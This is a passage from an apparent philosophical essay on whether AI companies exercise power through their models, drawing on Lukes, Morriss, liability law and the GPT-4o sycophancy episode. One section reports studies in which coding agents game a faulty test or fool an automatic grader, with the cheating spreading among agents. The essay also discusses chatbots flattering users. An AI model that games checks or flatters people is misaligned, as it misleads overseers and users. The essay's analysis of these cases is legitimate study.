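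A company needs time to confirm a report and find the cause of the fault, so it would be unreasonable to count every answer given in the first hour against it. How much time it deserves depends partly on how quickly it could act if it wanted to. A company that can replace a model overnight cannot reasonably excuse a six-week delay over a serious fault by saying that it was still investigating.

Withdrawing a system can also do harm. During States United's study, Google's AI stopped answering many election questions in prose and gave lists of links instead. The links could not misstate a deadline, but the lists never recommended the state's official election site, which the written summaries had named in 55.6 percent of cases. A voter who used to get a mostly reliable explanation now had to pick from nine or ten websites. Google could have predicted the drawbacks of both formats, and it chose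 between them for everyone who searched, which looks more like an exercise of power than any single wrong answer does.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European law contains a test that looks much like Lukes's. The 1985 directive on defective products excused producers if the science of the time could not have revealed a defect. In 2024 the European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace it. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and they expressly treat software, including AI systems, as a product.

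Under the new directive, a manufacturer still escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, the manufacturer is held to the most advanced knowledge of the time, whatever its own staff knew. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the Court of Justice added that this knowledge must have been accessible. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a company could not be expected to know about.

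A widely shared paper on emergent misalignment is much easier for developers to find than research in the Manchurian journal. Results that a competitor keeps to itself are as hard to find as that research, or harder, since no library has them. Companies do much of the best AI research and do not publish all of it. Oddly, the less they share with one another, the more defects count as undiscoverable under the defence.

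The new directive also changes the time at which knowledge is judged. The 1985 rules considered the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The new directive adds the period in which the product is still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply software updates has that control. The natural reading is that a company cannot defend itself by showing that a defect was undiscoverable at launch if it became discoverable while the company could still have sent out a correction. Lawyers will probably dispute this reading because the text joins the two times with "or". But it fits the case of the dangerous advice about medicines, in which the company's position changed between February and April.

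Member states can still exclude the defence. Those that had already excluded it, as Finland and Luxembourg had for all products, may keep their rules. A state that wants to exclude it now may do so only for particular categories of product, and must show that the change is proportionate and justified by the public interest.

None of this is a theory of power. If a country abolishes the defence, companies there will have to pay for some defects they could not have discovered, but that does not mean they will have exercised more power over their customers. The directive can also make an importer pay for harm caused by a defective product made outside the EU, although the importer may have had no say in its design. Lawmakers have reasons for such rules that are unrelated to power. For example, an injured person needs someone within reach to sue, and a business can insure itself more easily than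 she can.

The directive also leaves out many harms that are relevant to the study of power. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data. A voter who stays at home because a chatbot gave her the wrong election date therefore has no claim under the directive, even if the company had known for two years that its chatbot made such mistakes.

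## Morriss: having a power without exercising it

Lukes's test applies to something a company has already done, whereas Peter Morriss starts from what a company is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987; second edition 2002), Morriss harshly criticizes most earlier writers. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of notes that quotes the book at length, includes his early conclusion that "our academic emperors wear very little in the way of clothes". Lukes is one of the writers he criticizes, but considers the book the most acute and systematic analysis of the concept.

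For Morriss, power is a disposition, a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a British prime minister can have the power to dissolve Parliament even when she doesn't want an election.

Human powers differ from fragility in that a person with everything she needs to use an ability may still decide not to, whereas a glass can't choose whether to break. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom Lukes follows here, called such abilities "two-way powers". For example, OpenAI can rewrite ChatGPT's standing instructions tonight or leave them alone.

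### Power, its use and its means

Morriss warns against two mistakes about power. One is the exercise fallacy, which is to treat having a power as the same as using it. Lukes thinks Dahl and his followers committed it when they looked for the powerful among those who won political disputes.

An AI company can have power over newspapers without ever using it. Suppose that millions of people get their news through the company's chatbot, and an official who examines five years of answers finds that the chatbot never hid a paper that had criticised the company. She would be wrong to conclude that the company has no power over newspapers, because the company may never have wanted to hide one. An editor who softens an article about the company, in case it hides his paper, recognises that it could do so even though it never has.

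The vehicle fallacy is to equate a power with whatever gives its owner that power. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, and weapons are a vehicle of military power. Lukes gives the example of the United States, which had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and in Iraq after 2003 but could not get its way.

Someone who ranked AI companies by the number of chips they own, and presented this as a ranking of their power over the public, would commit this fallacy. A company that owns a vast data centre could run a chatbot that nobody uses, while one that rents a modest amount of computing could run the app that half the teenagers in a country ask about their health.

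In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Dowding objects that this is no fallacy if we measure resources relationally. What a million dollars can do for its owner depends on how much money everyone else has, so we must count their money too. He concludes that strategy belongs in the concept of power. He also mentions studies of American state supreme courts, where each judge has one vote. They found that when judges vote in order of seniority, the decision goes with the first voters more often than under other orders, so a vote that the others hear first apparently has more influence.

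Dowding's point improves the ranking of AI companies a good deal. An analyst who followed him would ask how many people use each chatbot, what else they could use, and how rivals would respond if one company changed its product. But answering these questions more or less amounts to finding out what each company can do. So even if Dowding is right that we can measure power through resources, it doesn't follow that counting chips is enough. He also treats knowledge as a resource, which matters here because what an AI company can do about a fault often depends on what it knows.

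### Affecting and effecting

Lukes wrote in 1974 that all talk of power rests on the idea that one party in some way affects another. Morriss replies that this describes influence, and that power is about *effecting*. To affect something is to alter or impinge on it in any way, while to effect something is to "bring about or accomplish it". One affects a person, who already exists, but effects a state of affairs, which may not exist yet.

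He supports this with three cases from earlier writers. In the first, a man shows a full wallet and gets robbed; Abizadeh later changed him into a giver of alms. In the second, a driver overturns his car and the insurance company has to pay. In the third, a financier goes bankrupt and ruins thousands of people who had trusted him with their savings. Each man affects other people, the financier disastrously, but it would be odd to say that any of them exercises power.

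It is unclear whether Morriss thinks that people can effect only what they intend. He explains "effect" with two verbs, "bring about" and "accomplish", and only the second implies intention. A careless smoker who starts a forest fire by accident has brought it about but has not accomplished it. Morriss's examples favour "accomplish". The financier is meant to be someone who merely affects others, but if bringing something about were enough, he would have effected his investors' ruin. Abizadeh also ties "effect" to the agent's aims, using it to mean realising a preference, intention, objective or plan. But he says that this is his own stipulation, and he counts some unintended effects because the agent favoured them.

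Morriss does not say in this passage that an effect must be intended. Elsewhere he sets intention aside, pointing out that a man who can't get out of a locked room will not care whether someone locked him in on purpose, someone did it by mistake, or the wind blew the door shut. But that remark is about what the man lacks, not what anyone did to him. Morriss seems not to require intention for having a power, and to leave it unclear whether he requires it for exercising one.

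All three examples fit a reading that does not mention intention, on which an agent effects an outcome when she settles whether it happens. This is close to Gilabert's idea of voluntarily determining an outcome. The man with the wallet did not know about the thief, so he could not settle whether there would be a robbery. The driver had lost control of his car, and the financier had lost control of his business. On this reading, a financier who knew that a risky deal would ruin his investors, regretted it and signed anyway would have effected their ruin. That seems right, but a reading that required him to want their ruin would imply that he had not effected it.

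### How "delve" got into speech

ChatGPT seems to have changed how some people talk, although nobody is known to have wanted this. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development investigated the change in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, first posted in 2024 and later expanded. They had ChatGPT polish emails, essays, academic papers and news articles, and recorded which words it kept adding, to find the words it uses more often than people do.

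They then looked for those words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours of speech. Some words might have become more popular anyway, so the researchers compared each one with synonyms that ChatGPT does not favour. For "delve", these could include "examine" and "explore". After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, speakers' use of words such as "delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" rose abruptly compared with the synonyms. An earlier version of the study covered about 280,000 talks. *The Verge* reported from that version that speakers used some of the favoured words up to 51 percent more often in the 18 months after the release than in the three years before.

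A professor may be reading out a talk that ChatGPT helped her write, in which case her own habits need not have changed. Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek dealt with this problem in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) by using only unscripted conversation, 22.1 million words from podcasts about science and technology. They too found that speakers used the words associated with AI more after 2022, though the increase was moderate and the words' synonyms showed no clear trend. They leave open whether AI caused the change or sped up one that was already happening. People who make technology podcasts also probably use chatbots more than most people do, so the finding may not hold for the whole population.

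If ChatGPT did cause the change, OpenAI affected how people speak, but it is hard to find anything that it effected. It did not choose "delve", gained nothing from the word's popularity, and for the first year or so had no particular reason to think about it. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025) found no clear evidence that the model's architecture or training text caused its overuse of the word, and only mixed evidence that its training on human preferences did.

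By early 2024 people were joking in public about how often ChatGPT used "delve". From then on OpenAI could have discouraged this in training, so the company was better able to determine whether the word kept spreading. The jokes also affected how people wrote. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" soon became less common in academic papers, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but people didn't joke about, continued to become more common. A company that wanted to change people's vocabulary would apparently have most success with words that people don't notice.

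### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes between ability and what he calls ableness. Ability is what an agent can do across a range of normal circumstances, and ableness is what it can do in its actual circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates a similar distinction with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, but she can't serve now.

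A developer can lose its ableness to correct a model while keeping the ability. If it lets people download a model and then discovers a fault, its engineers can fix the copy on its own servers but can't reach the copies on other people's machines. Their skill hasn't changed, but they are able to correct the fault only for people who use the developer's copy. A company that runs its model only on its own servers keeps its ableness unless a court forbids it to change the model or a fire destroys the last good version.

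An agent's ableness grows as people resist it less, even if the agent has gained no new skill or resource. A chatbot company could therefore become able to change more minds just because its users had grown more trusting. Lukes points out that the broader ability instead increases with the amount of resistance the agent could overcome. A company that can persuade only people who already trust it may have a great deal of ableness this year and lose most of it after one scandal.

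Barry thought Morriss's concept of ableness was useful but was not power, because power needs some resistance to overcome. Morriss answered that it would be strange if a powerful person became powerless just because everyone had stopped resisting. His answer is especially convincing for AI, because if Barry were right, a company would have some power over users who doubted its chatbot but none over users who believed everything it told them.

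### A remedy nobody has found

Suppose a developer wants to stop its model from encouraging delusions, and there is a way to do it that nobody has found. It is hard to say whether the developer has the power to stop the behaviour. A trained model is basically a very long list of numbers, and the developer's engineers can set each number to any value they like. If some combination of values would remove the fault and leave everything else intact, the engineers are able to type it in, but they don't know what it is.

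Philosophers sometimes distinguish two senses of "can" in such cases. In the causal sense, an agent can produce a result if one of the acts open to her would produce it. In the epistemic sense, she must also know which act that is. A related distinction is between being able to do something by luck and being able to do it at will. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was evidently able to roll one, but not at will.

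The causal sense of power alone gives absurd results. Anyone with a telephone would have the power to ring the one person who could lend her a million pounds, even if she didn't know who that was, and any author with a keyboard would have the power to write a better novel than *Middlemarch*. So when we ask what a developer can do about a fault, we should use the epistemic sense, at least at first.

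But the epistemic sense leaves out people who don't know the answer but could soon find it. Suppose the locked safe's combination is three numbers, each from 0 to 99, which makes a million possible combinations. At ten seconds per attempt, a burglar with eight hours can try 2,880 of them, which gives him about a 0.3 percent chance. He can't open the safe tonight in any useful sense. The owner of the building could try every combination in about 116 days without stopping, so she has the power to open it by next year, and she may have the power to open it by lunchtime if she can ring the manufacturer.

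When we say that a developer can correct a behaviour, we should therefore say how soon. A developer with a reliable way to search for the remedy has the power to correct the behaviour eventually, and how soon depends on its staff, computers and effort. A developer that has no idea where to look may have the power only to start a research project. It would be misleading to tell users that such a company could fix the problem if it wanted to, though it might be fair to say that it could try harder.

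The developer can usually also stop the behaviour by taking the model out of service, which requires no new discovery. So it may have the power to stop the behaviour but lack the power to do so without depriving people of something useful. Companies have an obvious motive to treat the two as the same, because saying they can't fix the problem yet sounds much better than saying they could stop it today but users would lose the version that is good at mathematics.

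### The April update, stage by stage

These distinctions help describe the flattery in GPT-4o more precisely. The table dates OpenAI's discovery of the problem to Sunday 27 April 2025.

| Stage | Ability to affect users | Ability to correct the flattery | What OpenAI exercised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discovery (24 to 26 April) | Yes | It had the means, but did not know that there was anything to correct | Its power to release a model, but probably not a power to flatter people |
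| After discovery (27 April) | Yes | Yes, much of it within hours | Nothing further, unless it delayed |
| Withdrawal (late 27 to 29 April) | Yes | Yes | Its power to correct the model, and its power to keep the milder flattery of the March version |

The third column changes while the second stays the same because, as with Goldman's test, OpenAI's power to correct the model depended on what it had noticed. On the Friday it had an older version it could restore, but its position was rather like that of a homeowner who has a fire extinguisher in the kitchen and doesn't know that the attic is on fire. Whether we say she was able to put out the fire depends on whether we mean the equipment she had or what she could have decided to do.

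The first row would change if, as some employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a team at OpenAI had already identified the sycophancy. The company would then have had both the older model and the knowledge that it might be needed, though with different people. If a bank's night guard knows the combination of the safe and its manager has the authority to open it, the bank can open the safe as soon as the two of them talk. Similarly, a company can have an ability but fail to use it because its staff did not talk to each other.

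The last row contains the clearest exercise of power over the flattery. When OpenAI restored the March version, it knew roughly how that version behaved and had the means to serve something else. Its choice determined whether users got the milder flattery, so the company effected that flattery, on the reading of "effecting" that best fits Morriss's examples. Abizadeh's tests gave much the same result, but they required a guess about what the company favoured, and this reading doesn't.

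The extreme flattery of the first few days is still useful evidence about power. If a man leans on an unmarked switch in a strange basement and the whole street goes dark, it would be odd to say that he exercised a power to black out the street. But he has learned that he can do it, and his neighbours, who have learned it too, may reasonably ask him to stay out of the basement. Abizadeh likewise thinks the man with the wallet had the power to get himself robbed all along, given the muggers nearby.

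OpenAI learned from its accident that it could make ChatGPT much more flattering to all its users overnight by changing a few reward signals. It could presumably do so again on purpose, because it knows what it changed. The same is true to some extent of "delve". If a chatbot can spread a word by accident, its developer might be able to spread one deliberately, such as a politician's preferred name for a tax.

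However, producing an effect by accident does not always show that an agent has the power to produce it. A woman who rolls a six has not shown that she can roll sixes at will. We need to know whether the effect would follow again if the agent tried to produce it. The controllers could very probably reproduce the model's behaviour. It is harder to say whether they could reproduce its effects on users' beliefs and moods, since nobody has measured what those few days of flattery did to them.

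### Three reasons for asking

Morriss gives three reasons for talking about power (practical, moral and evaluative), and they support different answers to the question of whether OpenAI had power or exercised it.

For practical purposes, people mostly need to know what others can do for them or to them. A hospital considering building its appointment system on a company's model should ask whether the company can change the model overnight without telling anyone. It should not be reassured that the company has never done so. Lukes adds that we may also need to know what powerful people might do under pressure or when behaving irrationally, which we cannot fully learn from their past conduct. In the dialogue Hayward and Lukes, he says that liberals need such knowledge to design institutions that restrain the powerful, and they need it before anything goes wrong.

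Moral questions are about what people did or failed to do, and for Morriss a lack of power matters to such questions as an excuse. So nobody should blame OpenAI for failing to restore the old model on the Friday if it did not know about the flattery, though one may still blame it for releasing a model without testing for sycophancy. It would have had no such excuse if it had waited until June to restore the old model. Lukes wants to tie power to responsibility more closely than Morriss does, but they could agree about that case.

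Evaluative questions are about whole societies. Morriss divides them into whether people have the power to meet their own needs, and whether they are free from the power of others. He insists that the two questions can have different answers. For example, a farmer whose language no chatbot handles well may be worse off than her neighbours without being in anybody's power. Morriss says one can criticise the arrangements behind this without showing that anyone intended or foresaw the harm.

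Lukes accepts that it is a fallacy, and a rather paranoid one, to assume that whenever people lack power, someone powerful must have caused it. But he denies that the two questions are as separate as Morriss suggests. Landlords who discriminate, for example, keep other people powerless on purpose. He also thinks that when we call the farmer's situation an injustice and not just bad luck, we do so because we believe somebody could improve it. His argument is persuasive about landlords but less so about the farmer, since people may regard her situation as unjust before they have any idea who could change it.

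Someone who asks whether ChatGPT's users are free from the power of others will care more about what OpenAI can do than about what it has done. The political philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave who still has a master, even though the master happens to be kind and never interferes. ChatGPT's users are far freer than that, because they can close the app and many can use other chatbots. But if it troubles them that one company could change how ChatGPT speaks to them, or even how they speak, they have had the same reason to be troubled every day that the company changed nothing.

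## When the AI system stands between its controllers and the effect

OpenAI could change how ChatGPT spoke to people, but the model itself wrote the flattering answers of April 2025, in conversations that no employee was reading. So someone who agrees that an unintended effect can be an exercise of power may still doubt that this one was an exercise of OpenAI's power. Perhaps the company only released a model, and what the model told people was not something the company did.

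### One act under many descriptions

When Davidson's man flipped the light switch and alerted a prowler without meaning to, he performed one action that can be described in two ways. Elizabeth Anscombe had already made the point in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man who, with the same strokes, saws a plank, saws oak, saws one of Smith's planks and makes a squeaky noise. Davidson held that what someone does is his action if it is intentional under at least one description. So if the man means to saw the plank but does not know it is Smith's, sawing Smith's plank is still his action, though he does not do it intentionally.

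A description of an action can also include its effects. The philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze or stretch an account of what someone did. In his example, which Fockner (2013) repeats in *What is the accordion effect?*, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. Davidson's version is that "an agent causes what his actions cause".

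An AI company releases a model, the model gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, and she believes it. We can describe the company's action as releasing a model, giving her a wrong date, or misleading her.

Feinberg thought that the accordion works only where the language has a suitable verb. We can't say that a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident "accidented" anybody. The verb matters most when there is another person in between, since causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. "Misled" applies easily at both steps, because a wrong road sign misleads people and so does whoever put it up. But it sounds slightly wrong to say that OpenAI flattered its users, perhaps because we expect a flatterer to have chosen the words. Still, it would be rash to base a theory of power on which verbs English happens to have, and Davidson's version of the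 accordion does not depend on them.

The accordion effect shows that an outcome can be something the controllers did, even though it came about through a machine. It doesn't show by itself that anyone exercised power. Peter killed Paul by opening a door, but he exercised no power over him.

### Where the stretching stops

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that when another person's free and deliberate act intervenes, the later effects usually no longer count as something the first person did. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) discusses one of their examples. A man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Because the stranger acted deliberately, burning down the forest counts as the stranger's act rather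 than the smoker's.

*Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward 2014) quotes their explanation that the simplest cases of responsibility are those where we just say "He did it", as when a man breaks a stick. We treat more distant harms the same way as long as they look like extensions of what he did, which they no longer do if a stranger intervenes with a can of petrol. Honoré later gave a different reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Without such a limit, we would have to share all our successes and failures with everyone who made them possible, and a student's exam result would belong as much to her doctor as to her.

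The principle has exceptions. If I leave my car unlocked overnight in New York, my carelessness is still a cause of its theft, because thieves so often take such opportunities. Lipton thinks Hart and Honoré should have allowed more exceptions. In a case they discuss, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy pretending to be the lift operator invites a man to step in. We blame the boy, but the open shaft still seems to be a cause of the man's injuries.

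A chatbot's users can stop the accordion in this way. If a swindler tricks a chatbot into writing letters that cheat a pensioner out of her savings, he resembles the stranger with the petrol, though if every developer knows that swindlers do this, he is more like the New York car thief. A woman who resigns because a chatbot called her business plan brilliant is different, since she is not exploiting anyone's mistake and she acted on what the chatbot told her. Honoré says we would naturally describe a person who deceives someone as causing her to act, and he treats misinforming her as at least similar.

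It is less clear whether the model's own behaviour could break the causal link between its controllers and the effect. Hart and Honoré allowed freak events to break the link, as well as free acts. If a man knocks someone down and a tree happens to fall on the victim at that moment, the man caused the bruises but not the death. But Honoré points out that a condition that already exists when someone acts does not break the link, however extraordinary it is. If you hit a man whose skull is unusually thin, you still caused the fracture. A hidden fault in a finished model is more like the thin skull than the tree, although it is in the instrument and not the victim. The tree would have fallen anyway, whereas GPT-4o flattered people because of how OpenAI had trained it, and it was already disposed to do so when it was released.

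That leaves the possibility that the model's behaviour is a free and deliberate act. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, deny that current AI programs have intentions in the way that people do. They regard the programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people. If they are right, the model does not come between its controllers and the effect in the way that a person acting freely and deliberately would.

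*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) comes close to the opposite view. It argues that some advanced AI systems are no longer just instruments of existing institutions but centres of power themselves, and that we should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. The paper limits this claim to how the systems function and does not conclude that they are persons. One can accept that a system screens thousands of job applicants with hardly any human involvement and still doubt that it freely chooses whom to reject.

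Even if the AI system did choose freely, its controllers might still have exercised power, because powerful people mostly work through the free acts of others. A general captures a city through soldiers who each decide to advance. He exercises power through their decisions because they are acting for him, whereas the stranger with the petrol was not acting for the smoker. So whether an AI system is an agent matters less than whether it works for its controllers and under their control.

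### Lazar's criterion

Lazar holds that the power belongs to a system's designers or deployers as long as they have effective control of it, and that a system that only applies rules somebody programmed may be just a tool. But if the system's programming comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, then "perhaps the computing system itself exercises power". As a rough guide, he suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A does not have to be conscious or a moral agent. He gives ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users.

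ChatGPT is an odd example under this criterion. OpenAI removed much of the flattery in one night by rewriting the system prompt. If that counts as effective control, OpenAI held the power. If it doesn't, because nobody at OpenAI chose any particular answer, then the heads of most large organisations do not effectively control them either. It is also unclear in what sense ChatGPT could do otherwise. Its answers to the same question may vary, but that isn't enough to show that it could, because rolls of a die vary too.

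The criterion nevertheless suggests an argument that companies do not exercise power through the learned behaviour of their systems:

1. Controllers exercise power through an AI system's behaviour only if they effectively control that behaviour.
2. Nobody effectively controls behaviour that a system has learned.
3. So controllers do not exercise power through a system's learned behaviour.

Lazar does not make this argument, but another of his papers could be used to support the second premise. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) writes that nobody knows why large models acquire the abilities they do, or can predict which ones will appear as the models grow. To improve a model, researchers add data and computing power, perhaps adjust some settings, and see whether it performs better.

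People can control things they don't understand. Brewers made reliable beer for centuries before anyone knew what yeast was. They tasted each batch, threw away the bad ones and used some of a good one to start the next. AI developers don't fully understand their systems either, but they work in much the same way, and the method often succeeds.

One might object that beer is fairly stable, whereas a chatbot's answer can depend on a single word in the question. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that my agency does not extend to the results of actions I induce in other people for a similar reason, which is that the causes of those results are so sensitive to circumstances. *Dretske on the metaphysics of freedom* (1993) replies that the results of my own actions can be just as sensitive and still be mine. For example, a golfer still holed the putt even if the ball would have missed had one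 blade of grass been longer.

The argument's main problem is that "effective control" can mean two things. If it means determining each thing the system does, the second premise is true, since no developer decides each answer, but the first is false. Generals and newspaper editors exercise power through what their people do, even though no general decides each soldier's steps and no editor chooses every word. If effective control means being able to shape or correct the general pattern of behaviour in reasonable time, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false of many systems, including ChatGPT. The argument seems strong only if one switches meanings halfway through.

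The argument does hold for some systems, such as downloaded models whose copies the developer can no longer reach, because the developer then controls neither the individual answers nor the overall pattern.

### Whether controlling the release is enough

Companies also decide whether to release a system, whether to keep it running and when to withdraw it, which is the natural reply to someone who says that companies have no control. The sceptic can accept this and still argue, as a Weberian would, that the company exercised power only in releasing the model, because controlling whether a system is available does not give the company control over its effects.

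Behaviour that controllers don't choose can still become partly theirs if they let it continue. The manager of a radio station can't decide what the host of a phone-in programme will say, but she can replace a rude host with a polite one. If she hires a stranger who insults the first caller, she exercised power in giving him the programme, but the insult is his. If she keeps him on through six months of complaints, listeners can reasonably say that rudeness is now the station's policy, even though the host is a free adult who chooses his own insults. An AI company has less room to attribute its system's behaviour to someone else, because no other person stands between the company and the effect.

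The manager's position changes because she learns roughly how the host behaves and could broadcast someone else. By the same reasoning, a company that knows how its model tends to behave, and could serve a different one, chooses the behaviour when it chooses the version, as OpenAI did when it restored the March version. Before the company knows how the model tends to behave, the sceptic is largely right that it has chosen only to release it.

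Someone who decides no individual case can still have great power by choosing the pattern that decisions follow. Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to help decide whether to detain people before trial. Its chief executive does not rule on anybody's bail, but he could tell his engineers to build in one understanding of fairness and not another. That change might affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which is more influence than any single judge has.

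### A disobedient employee or a faulty tool

OpenAI's written rules discouraged flattery, so the model's behaviour looks a little like disobedience. Employers are often liable for what disobedient employees do. In 1862 an English court held a London omnibus company liable when one of its drivers pulled across a rival's omnibus, although the company had given its drivers a card forbidding them to do so. But it would be strange to say that the company exercised power over the rival's passengers, because the driver acted against its instructions.

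Honoré's account explains how the company can be liable without having done anything to the passengers. Courts hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong because the employer bears the risk of such wrongs, not because it caused the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. As with the European directive, a company's liability is poor evidence that it exercised power.

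Ayres and Balkin draw partly on the law of employers and agents. They think that people who use AI should answer for it much as principals answer for human agents, and that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program in place of a person. But when a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than to a journalist who failed to check her sources, because a language model is a technology that somebody designed to respond to prompts. We should therefore ask whether the designers took reasonable care in training it, testing it and adding safeguards.

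Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that this approach gives too much weight to AI systems' lack of a mind. They argue that courts already infer or impute intentions for practical purposes, so they could treat some AI conduct as intentional without settling whether AI systems have minds. Yet Gervais and Nay too attribute the conduct to human principals, including those who neither foresaw nor wanted it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is more doubtful about applying agency law directly to AI, and uses it mainly to identify what can go wrong.

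Comparing the AI system to a tool makes the effect more clearly the controllers' own. If a builder's nail gun fires twice and the second nail breaks a neighbour's window, the builder broke the window, because no one else was involved. But he broke it by accident and exercised no power over the neighbour. If the system is instead compared to an employee, the employer's power is easy to see as long as the employee obeys, but when the employee disobeys, the act begins to look like the employee's alone.

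*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests comparing an AI agent to an escaped animal, which acts for itself but does not choose freely. One difficulty it notes is that if an agent misbehaves only occasionally and at random, its user may have no way of knowing that it is dangerous. A farmer whose bull gets out one night has not exercised power over the people it chases, but a farmer who keeps the bull beside a public footpath, knowing that walkers now stay away, probably has exercised power over them.

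Developers often train a model in ways that produce the behaviour their rules forbid. A closer parallel than these comparisons is a bank that forbids its staff to open accounts without customers' consent but sets sales targets that they can hardly meet otherwise. In 2016 American regulators fined Wells Fargo after its staff had opened a very large number of accounts that customers had not asked for. The staff broke the bank's rules in response to its targets, but they could have refused, so some of the blame was theirs. When a model breaks a written rule because training rewarded something else, there is no one in the employee's place to share the blame with the company.

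### Cheating that spreads among agents

The case is harder when many AI agents work together and influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. They ran on six commercial models, though most used gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

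Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

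When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

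Vaid's experiments show that such cheating can spread among agents whose instructions forbid it. They don't measure how often it starts in ordinary use, because all the tasks were programming tasks with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company runs 256 such agents to rewrite its billing software. One of the tests requires a bill of £310 for a household that uses 412 units, because somebody mistyped £130. An agent adds a line that returns £310 for exactly 412 units, and others copy it. From then on, the company bills every household that uses 412 units £310 and cuts off customers who do not pay.

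If the agents were people in separate firms, each copying of the cheat would be a new free act, and on Hart and Honoré's account nothing from the first copy onward would probably count as the original actor's doing. But here a single deployer chose the model, wrote the instructions, decided what each agent could read and let an automatic check accept the work. The cheating spreads within the company's own arrangements, and no outsider takes over at any point. The answer might change if the first cheat had come from a supplier's agents, since the supplier would then share in the result.

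The company could not have predicted which agent would cheat, but it could have changed how many did. It could have left out the sentence about acceptance, or used a model that reported the fault. A single warning from an honest agent also made a large difference if it came early enough. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that was not labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was labelled as accepted. So the company had a good deal of control over how common cheating was, if it knew what to change.

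The deployer might also have had very little time to react. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run of 100 agents on 71 mathematical problems, in which one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader and the trick spread through the group within 27 minutes. An engineer who looked in once an hour could have missed the spread entirely. A deployer that can't monitor agents that quickly still controls whether to use their work before someone has checked it.

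The overcharged households resemble the soldiers who spent a night on the wrong bridge because the radio garbled their commander's order. Nobody at the company chose £310, just as the commander did not choose the west bridge. But the households paid because the company billing them could cut off their electricity. The company exercised its power to make them pay, and the agents' cheating changed the amount. The builder with the nail gun had no such power over his neighbour.

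## Harm from AI where no one exercised power

A man with kidney disease asks a chatbot how to eat less salt. It recommends a salt substitute made of potassium chloride, which can be dangerous for people whose kidneys work badly, and a week later he is in hospital. The company had tested the chatbot on thousands of questions about kidney disease and had given the new version to a few users first. But the fault appears only when a question contains a rare combination of phrases, and no method known at the time could have revealed it. The company withdraws the version the evening it hears about him.

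This case is fictional, and real ones are seldom so clear-cut. On the strict definitions, nobody exercised power by making the man ill. Weber's definition requires that the company willed the illness, which it did not. Abizadeh's requires that the company favoured the illness or accepted it as part of a package, and it did neither. The harm fails Lukes's test because the company could not have found out about the fault. Morriss's examples suggest that effecting an outcome involves settling whether it happens, and the company did not settle whether the man fell ill. Yet he might reasonably feel that his case differs from being hit by lightning, because a company built the system that misled him.

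### Whether to widen the word

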